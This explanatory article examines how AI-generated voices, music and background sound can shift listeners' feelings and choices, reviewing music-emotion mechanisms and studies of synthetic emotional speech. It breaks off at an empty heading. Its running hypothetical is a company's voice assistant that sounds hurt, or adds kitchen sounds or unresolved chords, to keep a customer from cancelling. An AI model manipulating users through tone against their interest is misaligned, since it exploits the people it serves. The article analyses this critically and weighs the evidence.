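# Emotional manipulation through AI-generated voice, music and background sound

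## What emotional influence through generated audio is

Emotional influence through generated audio is the use of AI-made speech, music or other sound to change how listeners feel and, through those feelings, what they choose. Film composers, advertisers and shopkeepers have long used sound to influence people's feelings. Software can now produce such sound on request, in the middle of a conversation, in a tone that the company running it has asked for. The words can stay the same, so someone reading a transcript of the conversation may notice nothing unusual.

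For example, a user might tell a voice assistant to cancel a meal subscription. The assistant always replies with the same words, "I can cancel that now. Your last box arrives on Thursday. Shall I go ahead, or would you like to pause for a month instead?" The statements are true and both options are real. In the plain version, the voice is neutral and there is no background sound. In another version, the voice sounds hurt. It slows down, drops in pitch and almost breaks on the word "cancel". The company can also add soft piano or kitchen sounds, with a pan sizzling and someone laying plates on a table.

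The example has three channels of sound. Voice is the manner of speaking, including sighs and laughs. The music is the piano. Background sound is non-speech sound around a message or activity. Here it is the kitchen sounds, but it could also be rain, room noise, a chime or the jingle of a slot machine paying out. The channels can work alone or together, and their effects can differ. The hurt voice may make the user feel guilty while the kitchen sounds make them hungry.

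The company gains only if three steps follow one another. The sound changes a feeling (the user feels guilty), the feeling changes a choice (the user pauses instead of cancelling), and the choice serves someone else's interest (the company keeps a customer). Any of these steps can fail. The user may find a wounded computer ridiculous, or feel guilty and cancel anyway, or pause and be glad of it a month later. The first two steps are not sinister by themselves. An emergency operator's calm voice changes callers' feelings and actions for their own good. "Affective manipulation" is a working label for influencing people through their feelings by a wrongful method, and writers on the subject disagree about what makes a method wrongful.

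### The vocabulary of feeling and sound

Psychologists use several words for feelings that everyday speech runs together.

| Term | Meaning | Example in sound |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | Feelings in general, both emotions and moods | Anything from the jolt of a smoke alarm to the ease of an evening with quiet jazz |
| Emotion | A short reaction to something in particular | Fear at a sudden bang |
| Mood | A longer and weaker feeling with no clear object | Slight gloom after an hour in a café that plays slow, sad songs |
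| Valence | How pleasant a feeling is | Birdsong is pleasant to most people, a dentist's drill unpleasant |
| Arousal | How activated or calm a person is | Fast drumming tends to raise it, steady rain to lower it |
| Prosody | The pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm and pauses of speech, apart from its words | "Fine", spoken brightly and fast, or slowly on a falling pitch |
| Perceived emotion | The emotion a listener hears expressed in a sound | The user notices that the assistant sounds hurt |
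| Felt emotion | The emotion a listener has because of the sound | The user feels guilty, or annoyed, or nothing |

Valence and arousal are separate scales, and a sound can move a listener along one without the other. A lullaby and a win jingle are both pleasant, but only the jingle is rousing. A smoke alarm is as rousing as the jingle but far less pleasant.

The difference between perceived and felt emotion matters most for judging evidence. A listener can recognise sadness in a voice and stay unmoved, or feel a different emotion, such as guilt at a hurt tone. If people in an experiment correctly label a recording as sad, this does not show that the sound changed their feelings.

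### How a prompt becomes sound

A speech model produces spoken audio, either from text or directly in reply to a user's speech. Many models that start from text work in two stages. The model first predicts a sequence of small units of sound, each based on the text, any instruction about delivery, and the units before it. It draws each unit from a range of likely options, so the same request gives a slightly different performance each time. A second component then turns the sequence into a waveform, the record of air pressure over time that a loudspeaker plays.

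The same sentence can be spoken in different tones because writing specifies the order of the vowels and consonants but not their pitch, length or loudness. Developers train speech models on recordings of many people speaking in many moods, and from these a model learns a range of ways to deliver any given sentence. An instruction such as "sadly" narrows that range. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* introduced such instructions as "audio tags", which are plain-language commands placed inside the text. Google Cloud gives a pattern of a pacing tag, some spoken text, an expressive tag, then more spoken text. The subscription reply could carry one tag for a hesitant start and another for sadness before "Shall I go ahead", and the user would hear the resulting speech but not the tags.

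Software can also keep a speaker's tone while changing the words. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* describes a model that translates speech while preserving the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch.

Written instructions about delivery can change how listeners interpret synthetic speech, even when the words stay the same. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, Li, Nayak and Coler (2026) had a speech model, Qwen3-TTS, speak 24 short English sentences that could be sincere or sarcastic, all in one voice. The instructions asked for fast or slow speech, lively or flat pitch, and a loud or soft voice, in every combination, which made eight versions of each sentence. One instruction asked for a quiet voice, "almost like mumbling to yourself". Sixty-six listeners rated the recordings for sarcasm without any context. Loud versions scored about 0.3 of a point higher than soft ones on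 a five-point scale, while speed and pitch made no reliable difference.

The researchers had less precise control over the recordings than the design implies, though. They generated 100 candidates for each sentence and condition, then picked recordings in which the intended feature changed and the others barely changed. Individual listeners also agreed poorly with one another (0.15 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), although the average ratings were stable. Listeners rated the attitude they heard in the voice, not their own feelings.

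A generated voice can also have an emotional tone that nobody requested. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices, released the speech model Eleven v4 in September 2026. According to Eleven Labs Japan's press release *イレブンラボ、「演じる」AI音声モデル「Eleven v4」を提供開始* (2026), the model adjusts its delivery to the emotion and situation in the script before it takes any tags into account. A script about a departing customer might sound a little mournful by default, and a company that wants neutral delivery may have to ask for it.

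A text-to-music model generates a music recording from a written description. *A Survey on Cross-Modal Interaction Between Music and Multimodal Data* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that computers can represent music as a waveform, as a spectrogram (a chart of how strong each frequency is from moment to moment), or as symbols for notes and chords, much like a score. Developers train the models on recordings paired with descriptions, so that they learn which patterns of sound go with words like "gentle" or "wistful". Some models then predict the music piece by piece, as speech models do. Others start with random noise and remove it step by step until music that fits the description is left. Emotion is harder to specify in music than in speech. Li and colleagues point out that single notes have no fixed meaning, and that a whole piece often conveys an ambiguous emotion that people hear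 differently. A request for wistful piano therefore produces the sort of music that people tend to call wistful, but a particular listener may not hear it that way.

Models for background sound work from descriptions in much the same way. Generated sound of any kind is adaptive audio if it changes according to the system's estimate of the listener's state. For example, the piano might grow softer as the user's voice grows tense.

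### What products offered by late 2026

Conversation also depends on timing, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how the company's voice products handled it. The original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to write a reply, and a third model to read the reply aloud. Information could be lost between the stages, and responses were slow. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio within a single model but still waited for the user to fall silent. Uberti and Malkani explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that turn-based systems relied on a small separate model to guess when the user had finished. Guessing too soon cut the user off, and guessing too late delayed the reply.

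GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is "full-duplex", meaning that it processes incoming sound while it produces speech. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call another program. The user can also interrupt the model, and it can murmur "mhmm" while the user is still talking. On the subscription call, the company could therefore influence the user through sounds and pauses outside the reply itself, such as a sympathetic murmur while the user explains why money is short, or an awkward silence after they say "cancel". OpenAI says more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, including people who only dictate.

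Businesses can also use the same model. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers can control an agent's tone, pace and conversational style through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that callers ordinarily never see. The voice layer costs five cents a minute and works over the telephone, and customer support is one of the suggested uses. A meal company could therefore make its agent sound hurt by adding one sentence to the prompt, if the model's training and OpenAI's rules allow it.

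Google released its competing models in September 2026, and *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presents them as the company's most advanced for live dialogue. *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026) reported that the Extended Thinking version runs the Gemini Live assistant and voice features in Gmail and the note-taking app Keep. TechRadar's *Gemini Live just got a major upgrade* reported that the assistant can handle interruptions, and Google DeepMind advertises the models' ability to talk and stay silent at the right times. In July 2026, Google was testing settings that let users adjust the assistant's energy, warmth, formality and speed, according to *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds* (Pal, 2026). Being able to turn down the warmth gives users some protection against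 a voice that tries to coax them, but people who call a company's own telephone line may not have such a setting.

Scripted speech allows even finer control. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* describes a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, that separates the dialogue from "acting notes" on emotion, tone and volume. In *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) give the example of "I need you to stay calm", which a doctor might say gently to a frightened patient and a video-game character might shout before a battle. They report that about 75% of listeners preferred Eleven v4 to competing models in blind comparisons. This doesn't show whether the speech changed what listeners felt or did. Eleven v4 accepts tags for laughs, whispers, long pauses and background sounds such as rain or a slamming door. A faster version has the same expressive functions and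 begins producing speech in about a tenth of a second, not counting network delays or the time a language model needs to write the reply. Eleven Labs Japan lists customer support, bookings and sales as the intended uses of this version.

Music-generation products accept mood as an ordinary instruction. Suno, a music-generation company, released its v6 models in September 2026, and *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) gives "Make a song that feels like midnight on a rooftop" as a sample request. Users can also change one section of a song in plain language and keep the rest. Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026) promotes its model for uses that include background music and brand jingles. The model is available to developers and to anyone with the Gemini app. ElevenLabs' *ElevenCreative* puts voice, music and sound effects on one platform. The subscription call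 is hypothetical, but a small firm could build it from products already on sale.

### Neighbouring problems

Voice-cloning fraud is one of three related worries about AI audio. A criminal copies a particular person's voice so that the victim mistakes who is speaking. The technology is widely available. Google DeepMind, for example, offers to copy a voice from seconds of reference audio, through a process that requires consent. The subscription user knows that a machine is talking, so defences against cloning do little here. OpenAI restricts GPT-Live to predefined voices, has safeguards against imitating real people, and adds a hidden watermark that marks supported audio as AI-generated, but a voice with all these protections can still sound hurt.

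False statements spoken aloud are also a separate matter. If the assistant falsely claimed that there was a fee for cancelling, the problem would be the claim itself, which the user could check. The example gives the user nothing to check. One might argue that a hurt voice falsely implies that somebody is hurt, but that argument belongs to the dispute over what counts as manipulation.

Of the three, emotional wording is the hardest to separate from emotional sound, because they often occur together. "We'd be heartbroken to lose you" affects someone reading an email as well as a caller. A rough test is to read the transcript, since any influence that remains in print comes from the words. Under this test, a song's lyrics count as wording but its melody does not.

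Studies of spoken AI persuasion can easily blur this line. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with an AI system for up to twelve minutes, while a control group only recorded their own opinions. When the researchers told the system to hold one of the two positions, opinions moved towards it, more strongly on the pro-feminist side. The study separates the system's arguments from the way it managed the conversation, and finds that flattery and accommodation, though almost universal, had no association with opinion change. But the researchers judged both from transcripts, and they did not vary the tone of voice, so their result concerns persuasive language rather than sound. Isolating the effect of sound requires a matched-content test, an experiment in which the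 words and options stay fixed and only the sound differs. For the meal subscription, that would mean giving some callers the neutral voice and others the hurt one, and counting how many in each group cancel.

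## How music, voices and background sound change feelings

The meal company's hurt voice can keep a customer only if it changes what the customer feels. Most of what psychologists know about this step comes from research on music, although for a long time few of them asked how music produces emotions. For *Emotional responses to music* (2008), Juslin and Västfjäll searched two databases for articles on music and emotion published from 1967 to 2007. They found 1,033 in one and 423 in the other, but only one article set out to test a theory of how music produces emotions.

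They proposed six mechanisms, none of them unique to music. Juslin later added rhythmic entrainment and aesthetic judgement, and described all eight in *From everyday emotions to aesthetic emotions* (2013).

### Eight mechanisms

| Mechanism | What sets it off | Speed | Influence of culture or personal history | Need for attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain stem reflex | Sudden, loud, harsh or fast-changing sound | Under a second | Low | None |
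| Rhythmic entrainment | A strong, steady beat | Slow | Low | Probably little |
| Evaluative conditioning | Sound that used to accompany something pleasant or unpleasant | Fast | High | None, and attention may weaken the effect |
| Contagion | Sound that resembles an emotional voice | Fast | Low | Probably little |
| Visual imagery | Often slow, repetitive, predictable music | Slow | High | Considerable |
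| Episodic memory | Music that the listener connects with a past event | Slow | High | Some, since the memory is conscious |
| Musical expectancy | A pattern that breaks off, changes course or resolves | Several seconds or more | High | Some |
| Aesthetic judgement | Qualities such as beauty or skill | Slow | High | Considerable |

Juslin and Västfjäll offered their ratings of the original six processes as preliminary hypotheses. The last column is partly an inference, because they rated listeners' awareness of each process and control over it, not attention itself.

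The brain stem, at the base of the brain, responds to sounds that may signal an urgent event. A crashing chord makes the heart beat faster before the listener has worked out what it was. This reflex may operate before birth, since loud music speeds up a fetus's heart and movements while soft music moderately slows them. The reflex can explain why a sound is rousing, soothing or unpleasant, but Juslin and Västfjäll concede that it is unclear how the reflex could produce a specific emotion.

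In rhythmic entrainment, a strong beat gradually pulls one of the body's rhythms, such as breathing or heart rate, towards its tempo. The listener then feels the bodily change as excitement or calm. App makers could easily build on this idea, but the evidence for heart rate is in doubt. Uppsala University's list of publications includes a 2024 paper on it by Juslin and four colleagues, subtitled "A plausible hypothesis in need of evidence?"

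Evaluative conditioning depends on repetition. A tune that is repeatedly paired with something pleasant comes to produce a pleasant feeling by itself, even if the listener doesn't notice the connection. In experiments from the 1950s, the psychologist Gregory Razran changed people's attitudes to pieces of music by giving them free lunches, at least when they did not know his purpose. Juslin and Västfjäll add that these associations can be hard to extinguish, and that people may react warmly to music they consider bad. A slot machine's win jingle presumably gets some of its appeal from conditioning, and a listener who once meditated to gagaku, Japanese court music, may feel calm on hearing it again. *Musical emotions in the absence of music* reports that genre labels alone sometimes set off stereotyped emotions.

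In contagion, the listener hears an emotion expressed in the sound and imitates the expression inwardly. The imitation produces the same emotion, either through feedback from the muscles or more directly in the brain. Music may be especially good at this because an instrument can exaggerate the qualities of an emotional voice. For example, a violin can be faster, louder and harsher than angry speech. Juslin and Västfjäll cite a brain-scanning study in which music activated areas that prepare the voice to make sounds, although the participants did not sing. They call this support tentative, and *The CODA Model*, a review of theories of musical emotion, lists several critics who find the mechanism too vague.

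Knowing that a sound does not come from a person may offer little protection against contagion. Juslin and Västfjäll hypothesise that part of the brain responds to an expressive instrument as though someone were speaking, whatever the listener knows. If so, a user who knows that the assistant is software could still catch the sadness in its voice. Contagion passes on the emotion that the listener hears, so a sad voice makes the listener sad. To feel guilty, the user also has to judge, at some level, that they have hurt somebody. Psychologists call this kind of judgement, about what an event means for one's goals and values, an "appraisal". A user who thinks it absurd to apologise to a meal subscription may never judge that they have hurt anyone.

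Visual imagery gives the listener more control. People respond to a landscape they picture while listening much as they would to a real one, but they can change or dismiss the picture. Slow tempo, repetition and predictable harmony seem to encourage images, and some therapists ask clients to describe what they see during a planned sequence of music. People differ widely in how readily they form mental pictures.

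Episodic memory evokes emotion when a song reminds the listener of a particular event in their life, such as a summer or a funeral, and the feeling returns with the memory. Juslin and Västfjäll suggest that this is one of the most frequent sources of emotion in music and that it commonly produces nostalgia. People remember more from the ages of about 15 to 25 than from the years on either side, and older adults respond more strongly to the music of their youth than to later hits. A company that knows a customer's age could make a fair guess at which decade its piano music should imitate, but it could not know whether the memory would be happy.

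Aesthetic judgement is the listener's evaluation of the music as music. According to Emotion Researcher's *Music and Emotion*, listeners make this judgement continuously and always end up liking or disliking the music, but the judgement produces an emotion only when they find the music extraordinarily good or bad. *Music-Evoked Emotions*, an overview of the field, says that Juslin added the mechanism to explain responses such as admiration and awe. Aesthetic judgement probably contributes little to the effect of music playing quietly behind a sales call.

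Several mechanisms may operate at once, which would explain bittersweet feelings. For example, a cheerful song can lift a listener's spirits through contagion but also sadden them because it was playing when a relationship ended. *Toward a Neural Chronometry for the Aesthetic Experience of Music* describes a simpler classification of mechanisms by Vuust and Kringelbach, with three groups: hardwired responses, associations from outside the music, and expectation. They put contagion among the associations, whereas Juslin and Västfjäll think culture has little influence on it. *Aesthetic Emotions in Music* reports a proposal by Brattico and Pearce that inattentive listening may produce ordinary emotions, while focused listening can produce aesthetic ones. If so, background music could still affect people who barely notice it.

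### Expectation and the delayed cadence

The remaining mechanism, musical expectancy, concerns what a listener expects to come next in the music, given its style. It excludes other surprises, such as a sudden bang or a concert that turns out better than the listener expected from the reviews.

A cadence is a group of chords that closes a phrase. In C major, the last two chords are usually G7 (the notes G, B, D and F) and then C (C, E and G). B is just below C and F is just above E, so listeners used to the style tend to expect B to move up to C and F to move down to E.

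Suppose a pianist plays one chord every two seconds: C, F, G7. The listener expects C at the six-second mark, and if it comes, the phrase closes neatly but without much excitement. Suppose the pianist instead plays A minor, which is close to the expected chord because it shares two notes with C. She then goes back to F, holds G7 for four seconds, and finally plays C, eight seconds later than the listener expected.

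The music theorist Leonard Meyer argued in 1956 that emotion arises in such gaps. The A minor chord blocks the expected ending and creates tension, and the final C releases it. Meyer thought that tension had little value without a satisfying resolution. He also suggested that playing with expectations could produce particular emotions, such as anxiety, hope or disappointment. Half a century later, Juslin and Västfjäll observed that researchers had not tested this suggestion. It is hard to test, partly because a piece sets up many expectations at once, over a few notes and over whole sections, and these differ from listener to listener.

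David Huron's 2006 account divides the experience into five responses, called ITPRA after their initials. Two come before the awaited event. In the imagination response, the listener pictures how things will turn out. In the tension response, the body gets ready as the moment approaches, most clearly during the long G7 in the example. The other three come afterwards. The prediction response is pleasant if the listener guessed correctly and unpleasant otherwise. In the reaction response, the listener quickly and automatically assumes the worst, and in the appraisal response, they assess the event more slowly and consciously. When A minor arrives, the prediction fails and the listener feels a small jolt, but soon recognises that nothing bad has happened. Huron thought this contrast made the eventual outcome more enjoyable.

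People learn these expectations. Juslin and Västfjäll describe a study in which five-year-olds could not tell that grossly dissonant chords were wrong, while nine-year-olds laughed at them. Children did not match adults at judging the order of chords until they were 11. Someone raised on different music may not hear the final C as late. If the user does know the style, the meal company could leave the piano on G7 while the assistant waits for an answer to "Shall I go ahead?" The unresolved chord might make the user uneasy, but it is hard to say whether that would lead them to pause the subscription or to cancel it faster.

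### Acoustic cues that voices and music share

Contagion requires the listener to hear an emotion in the sound. *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance* (Juslin and Laukka, 2003) reviewed 104 studies of vocal expression and 41 of music performance. Listeners recognised emotions about as accurately in music as in voices, and speakers and musicians used many of the same acoustic patterns to convey them.

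| Emotion | Speed | Loudness | Pitch | Tone quality | Start of each sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Fast | Loud | High and varied | Sharp, with strong high frequencies | Abrupt |
| Sadness | Slow | Quiet | Low, with little variation, often falling | Dull, with weak high frequencies | Gradual |
| Joy | Fast | Medium to loud | High and varied, often rising | Fairly bright | Abrupt |
| Tenderness | Slow | Quiet | Low, with little variation, often falling | Soft, with weak high frequencies | Gradual |

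Sadness and tenderness are almost identical in the table. The main difference is that sad speech and music tend to have small irregularities in pitch, loudness and timing, while tender speech and music are more even. Speed and loudness are therefore better guides to how activated a speaker is than to which emotion the speaker feels. An assistant that says "Shall I go ahead?" slowly and softly could sound wounded or kind, and which one the user hears may depend on whether the word "cancel" came just before.

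Music and speech may share emotional cues because both follow from the effects of emotion on the body. According to *Music Lessons for the Study of Affect*, slow music sounds sad because it resembles the slowed speech of depressed people. *Musical Enjoyment and Reward* lists six features of sad speech that composers can imitate: lower pitch, smaller steps between pitches, quieter sound, slower tempo, mumbled articulation and a darker tone. The effect of a pitch change depends on its size as well as its direction. *Cueing musical emotions* reports that lowering music by an octave makes it sound sadder, but that lowering it by two semitones makes it seem less tense and more pleasant than raising it by the same amount.

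A voice conveys emotion through a combination of acoustic features. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* describes a study of 14 affective states that measured 29 acoustic features of speech and picked out the 16 most informative. Ten of these concerned voice quality, four pitch, one speed and one loudness. A person whose voice is strained or breathy enough can sound upset even when speaking at an ordinary pace and pitch.

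Software can alter such qualities without changing the words. In *Even violins can cry*, researchers processed recorded speech to make the speaker seem to be smiling or, for comparison, the reverse. Sixty people rated the recordings. The smiling versions sounded more pleasant by about one point on the rating scale and more aroused by 1.27 points. Both differences are very large, at about two standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary). Adding a vocal tremor made speech sound less pleasant by only 0.19 of a point. Trained musicians were no more sensitive to the smile than other listeners. These vocal cues also influenced the emotions people heard in instrumental music. All of these ratings measure the emotion listeners perceived, which may differ from what they felt themselves.

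*Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* criticizes Juslin and Laukka's evidence. It accepts that most studies support a general resemblance between voices and music, but argues that the features that distinguish one emotion from another often differ between the two. Angry music is loud and fearful music is quiet, whereas angry and frightened voices are both loud. Happy music varies little in loudness, while happy speech varies a lot. On this view, sound conveys broad affect, such as high arousal, and listeners use the context to identify the specific emotion.

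People can recognize emotion in voices and music across cultures, but not perfectly. *Cross-cultural similarities and differences*, a handbook chapter, says that listeners can pick up emotion from the tone of speech without understanding the words. *Enjoying art* describes experiments in which musicians played the same melody to express different emotions, varying only features such as loudness, tempo and articulation, and listeners tried to identify each emotion. Performers and listeners relied on the same cues, and this seems to hold across cultural backgrounds. Familiarity still helps, as French and Japanese listeners were better at identifying emotional cues in their own language, even when software had made exactly the same acoustic changes to both. A gently regretful AI voice may therefore not have quite the same effect on French and Japanese users.

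### Background sound

Screams, roars and cries of pain sound rough, unlike ordinary speech. Roughness is the buzzing or rasping people hear when a sound fluctuates too fast to follow. *Musical Enjoyment and Reward* explains that these cries use a part of the acoustic range that other vocal sounds rarely do, so they capture attention and work well as alarms. They also engage brain structures below the cortex.

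Two musical tones can sound rough together when their pitches are close. The inner ear analyses nearby frequencies together, in ranges called critical bands. Tones sound smooth together if they are almost identical in pitch or more than a critical band apart. According to Juslin and Västfjäll, they sound harshest about a quarter of a band apart. *Enjoying art* reports that this kind of dissonance triggers defensive responses and negative emotions. A sound designer can therefore make a warning chime, or the room noise behind a message about missed payments, more disturbing without making it louder. There is good evidence for a short-lived effect on arousal and valence, but it does not establish that an hour of slightly rough room noise would leave anyone anxious.

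Rain and running water usually make a steady, fairly soft sound without abrupt changes, so they do little to trigger the brain stem reflex. This may be partly why people use them to relax. They can also bring a scene to mind, and nature is a recurring theme in the images people report while listening to music. Juslin and Västfjäll note that guided imagery with music may produce deep relaxation and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, but a recording of rain alone may do less. Personal history can also reverse the effect, and someone whose house has flooded may find the sound of rain upsetting.

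The effect of the meal company's kitchen sounds probably depends more on learned associations than on any property of the noise. A sizzling pan sounds close to a hiss, but it suggests dinner to people who have often heard one shortly before eating, and some of them will picture the food.

### Hearing one's own voice altered

*Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states* (Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether changing the tone of people's own voices could alter their emotions, even when they did not know about the change. In the experiment, described in Waseda University's *How do our own voices affect our emotional states?*, 112 people read a short story aloud while listening to themselves through headphones. After two minutes, software began gradually making their voices sound happier, sadder or more afraid, except in a control group.

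The participants answered questions about their feelings before and after reading. According to Science Friday's *The Emotive Power of Voice*, the researchers did not tell them that the questionnaire and the reading were part of the same experiment, which made it harder to guess what answers the researchers wanted. The software raised the pitch for happiness, for example, and added a tremble for fear. Its delay of about 20 milliseconds was too short for most people to notice.

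Only 16 participants, roughly one in seven, said they could tell that their voices had been altered, and the researchers excluded them from the final results. Among the rest, people who heard themselves sounding happier reported more positive moods than the control group, and people who heard themselves sounding sadder reported less positive moods. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, also indicated an emotional response. Participants did not adjust their pitch to cancel out the change, which they might have done if they had been comparing their voices with how they meant to sound.

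Aucouturier and colleagues interpret the result through self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own feelings partly from the evidence they would use to judge someone else's. In this view, a reader who hears a cheerful voice and takes it to be her own concludes that she must be fairly cheerful. The explanation fits the data, but emotional contagion would predict the same shift in mood, and the experiment does not clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

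The study is strong evidence that tone can change feelings when the words stay the same, because everyone read from a fixed text and most did not notice that the tone had changed. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a talking assistant's voice, because people may trust the sound of their own voice more than a company's, and a user who hears the assistant's hurt tone can recognise it and resist. The researchers released their method as free, open-source software. A voice service that plays callers' speech back to them through a headset could in principle use a similar method, and its users would have little reason to suspect it.

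### Whether music causes everyday emotions

Some scholars doubt that music makes people sad, happy or angry in the ordinary sense. They argue that emotions depend on how people appraise events. People become sad, for example, because they judge that they have lost something they care about. A slow cello melody involves no such loss, so listeners who call it sad must be recognising sadness in the music rather than feeling it. The philosopher Peter Kivy and the psychologist Vladimir Konečni have both defended versions of this view. The psychologist Klaus Scherer denies that music induces basic emotions but accepts that it may produce subtler feelings of its own.

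Juslin and Västfjäll reply that appraisal is only one way emotions arise. Conditioning, contagion and memory can produce sadness without any belief about a loss. They argue that a full emotion involves feelings, bodily changes, facial or vocal expression and a readiness to act, and they cite evidence that music affects each of these. *The CODA Model* reports that critics think Juslin and Västfjäll's framework underrates appraisal and mixes everyday emotions with aesthetic ones.

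Physiological measures help show whether music makes people feel emotions, because they do not depend on the listener's choice of words. If listeners only recognised emotions in music, their bodies would have no obvious reason to react. *Beauty Is How You Feel Inside* cites research in which music made people feel happy or sad, and their skin conductance and facial muscle activity changed too. When listeners felt chills, their heart rate, skin conductance and reported emotion all rose. Another study linked strong emotional responses to music with the release of dopamine in the brain's reward system, which also happens with food and sex.

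None of these measures identifies sadness by itself. Skin conductance tracks arousal and also rises during exercise. Facial muscles might move because a listener is copying an expression without feeling much. Dopamine is a sign of pleasure, and nobody in the dispute denies that music gives pleasure. *The same, only different* therefore proposes a stricter standard, under which arousal counts as an ordinary emotion only if bodily and mental responses both occur and are consistent with each other.

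Indirect tests offer another kind of evidence, since participants are less likely to guess what the researcher hopes to see. In studies that Juslin and Västfjäll collected, people who had heard happy music wrote down the numbers from 100 to 1 faster than people who had heard sad music, saw more happiness and less sadness in facial expressions, and gave higher estimates of their chances of success. These differences are hard to explain if the listeners had merely recognised the mood of a tune. But a general lift in energy and pleasantness could also explain them, without a distinct emotion of happiness.

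Juslin and Västfjäll also argue that music usually causes emotions rather than moods, because the reaction has an object, the music, and lasts only about 5 to 40 minutes. This reasoning fits a concert better than a telephone call, where a customer who hardly notices the piano in the background may have no object for the feeling. The customer may attribute it instead to the conversation or to the thought of losing next week's dinners.

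The evidence that sound changes how people feel is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can produce a chosen emotion. A company could still gain from the weaker effect, since a slightly gloomier or more agitated customer may choose differently, but it would have less control over the outcome. If a hurt voice mostly shifts valence and arousal, the situation and the listener's history determine which emotion they feel. The same recording might make one customer feel guilty and another feel that the company is trying to manipulate them.

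## How accurately AI systems produce an intended emotion in sound

If a company asks software for a sad voice, listeners may not hear sadness in the result, and those who do may not feel sad themselves. Researchers have tested which emotions listeners hear in generated sound much more often than which emotions they feel.

### Instructions and reference recordings

Developers mainly control the emotion of a synthetic voice through written instructions or reference recordings, which are short clips of someone speaking. Systems that use recordings commonly condense the clip into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and the speech model uses those numbers when it speaks new words. This can copy the clip's rhythm and melody as well as the speaker's identity, so a recording of a tearful actor might give the meal company a tearful assistant.

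Instructions control an AI voice less tightly than one would expect from their wording. In the sarcasm experiment, Li and colleagues measured the acoustic features of all the candidate recordings before choosing which to play. Recordings made with an instruction to speak loudly were on average only 2.6 decibels louder than those made with an instruction to speak softly, although recordings with the same instruction typically varied by 9 or 10 decibels. Asking for lively rather than flat pitch raised the variation in pitch from about 35 hertz to 40, which was also a small change compared with the differences among recordings made with the same instruction. Listeners heard clear contrasts because the researchers had chosen recordings that had them. A company that plays the first recording its model produces would have a less predictable voice.

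The loud recordings also sounded slightly less natural than the soft ones, so a stronger expression of attitude came at some cost in realism.

AI voice clones seem to lose some of the original voice's feeling. In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, 40 native Chinese speakers rated 320 statements that humans or AI clones spoke in a confident or doubtful tone. The human voices scored higher on most of the 16 scales, including emotional richness.

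### Recognising emotion in synthetic speech

In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, Fan and Liu (2025) compared the speech model Seed-TTS with human speakers. Two trained speakers recorded 20 Mandarin sentences with neutral content, such as "The package will arrive today", in happy, sad, angry, frightened and neutral tones. Seed-TTS produced the same sentences in the same tones. Thirty-eight people listened to a selection of the recordings and chose one of the five labels for each. They chose the intended label 79.82% of the time for human speech and 72.65% for synthetic speech, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

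The model came close to the human speakers on anger and happiness. The gap was wider for fear (61% against 69%) and widest for sadness (70% against 82%), the emotion the meal company wants. Listeners rated the emotions as equally intense in both kinds of speech, but human speech scored about 5.5 out of 7 for naturalness and synthetic speech only 4. Recordings sounded more natural with more jitter and shimmer, which are tiny irregularities in the pitch and loudness of a voice. Fan and Liu suspect that the model's speech was too smooth. This would fit the earlier finding that small irregularities help distinguish sad from tender speech, but a correlation with naturalness does not prove that smoothness caused the errors.

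The seven-point gap is also less certain than it looks. The main statistical test treats 1,900 judgements by 38 people as though they were independent. Fan and Liu made the model sound emotional by varying the punctuation and adding interjections, so its sentences may not have matched the human ones word for word.

In *Attractive synthetic voices* (Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri, 2025), 75 Americans heard four actors and four synthetic voices say "Kids are talking by the door", and judged whether each version sounded happy, sad, angry or none of these. They identified 67% of the emotions in human speech and 51.8% in synthetic speech. However, the researchers had generated the synthetic voices in December 2022 with commercial services that used different names for their emotional styles. One service offered "tired" where the experiment needed "sad", so a listener who correctly heard tiredness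 could still get the answer wrong.

Even these older voices often passed for human. Listeners whom Bruder and colleagues asked to sort the recordings recognised only 55% of the synthetic ones as synthetic, and did worst with those that sounded angry to them. The researchers speculate that people still expect machines to sound unemotional. If so, an emotional tone might make some listeners less likely to suspect that a voice is artificial.

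Listeners still found the human voices more attractive and were more willing to interact with them. They also preferred voices that sounded happy to them and gave lower ratings to those that sounded sad or angry, whether the speaker was human or not. The meal company's hurt-sounding voice could therefore make customers like the assistant less, even if it also makes them feel guilty.

### Telling listeners that a voice is artificial

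In a second experiment, Fan and Liu tested how people respond to a voice they believe is artificial. They told 27 people that all the voices they would hear were AI-generated and 26 others that all the voices were human, but both groups heard a mixture. Each recording accompanied a short scenario, such as a speaker announcing a change of schedule or asking for a donation.

People who believed the speaker was human gave ratings about 1.2 points higher for trust and 1.25 points higher for empathy, on seven-point scales. They were also more willing to donate and follow advice, at least in these imaginary situations. The label affected trust most when the voice was angry. Sad voices drew about 0.4 of a point more empathy than angry ones, but the gap was smaller among people who thought the speaker was human.

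A clear AI label may therefore weaken the influence of an emotional voice, but the experiment does not show how long this effect lasts. All the participants came from one Chinese university and heard only four short clips. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day may stop thinking about the label. Of all the measures in these speech experiments, the empathy ratings came closest to measuring what listeners felt, but the researchers did not ask whether a sad synthetic voice made listeners sad or guilty.

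### Asking for emotional music

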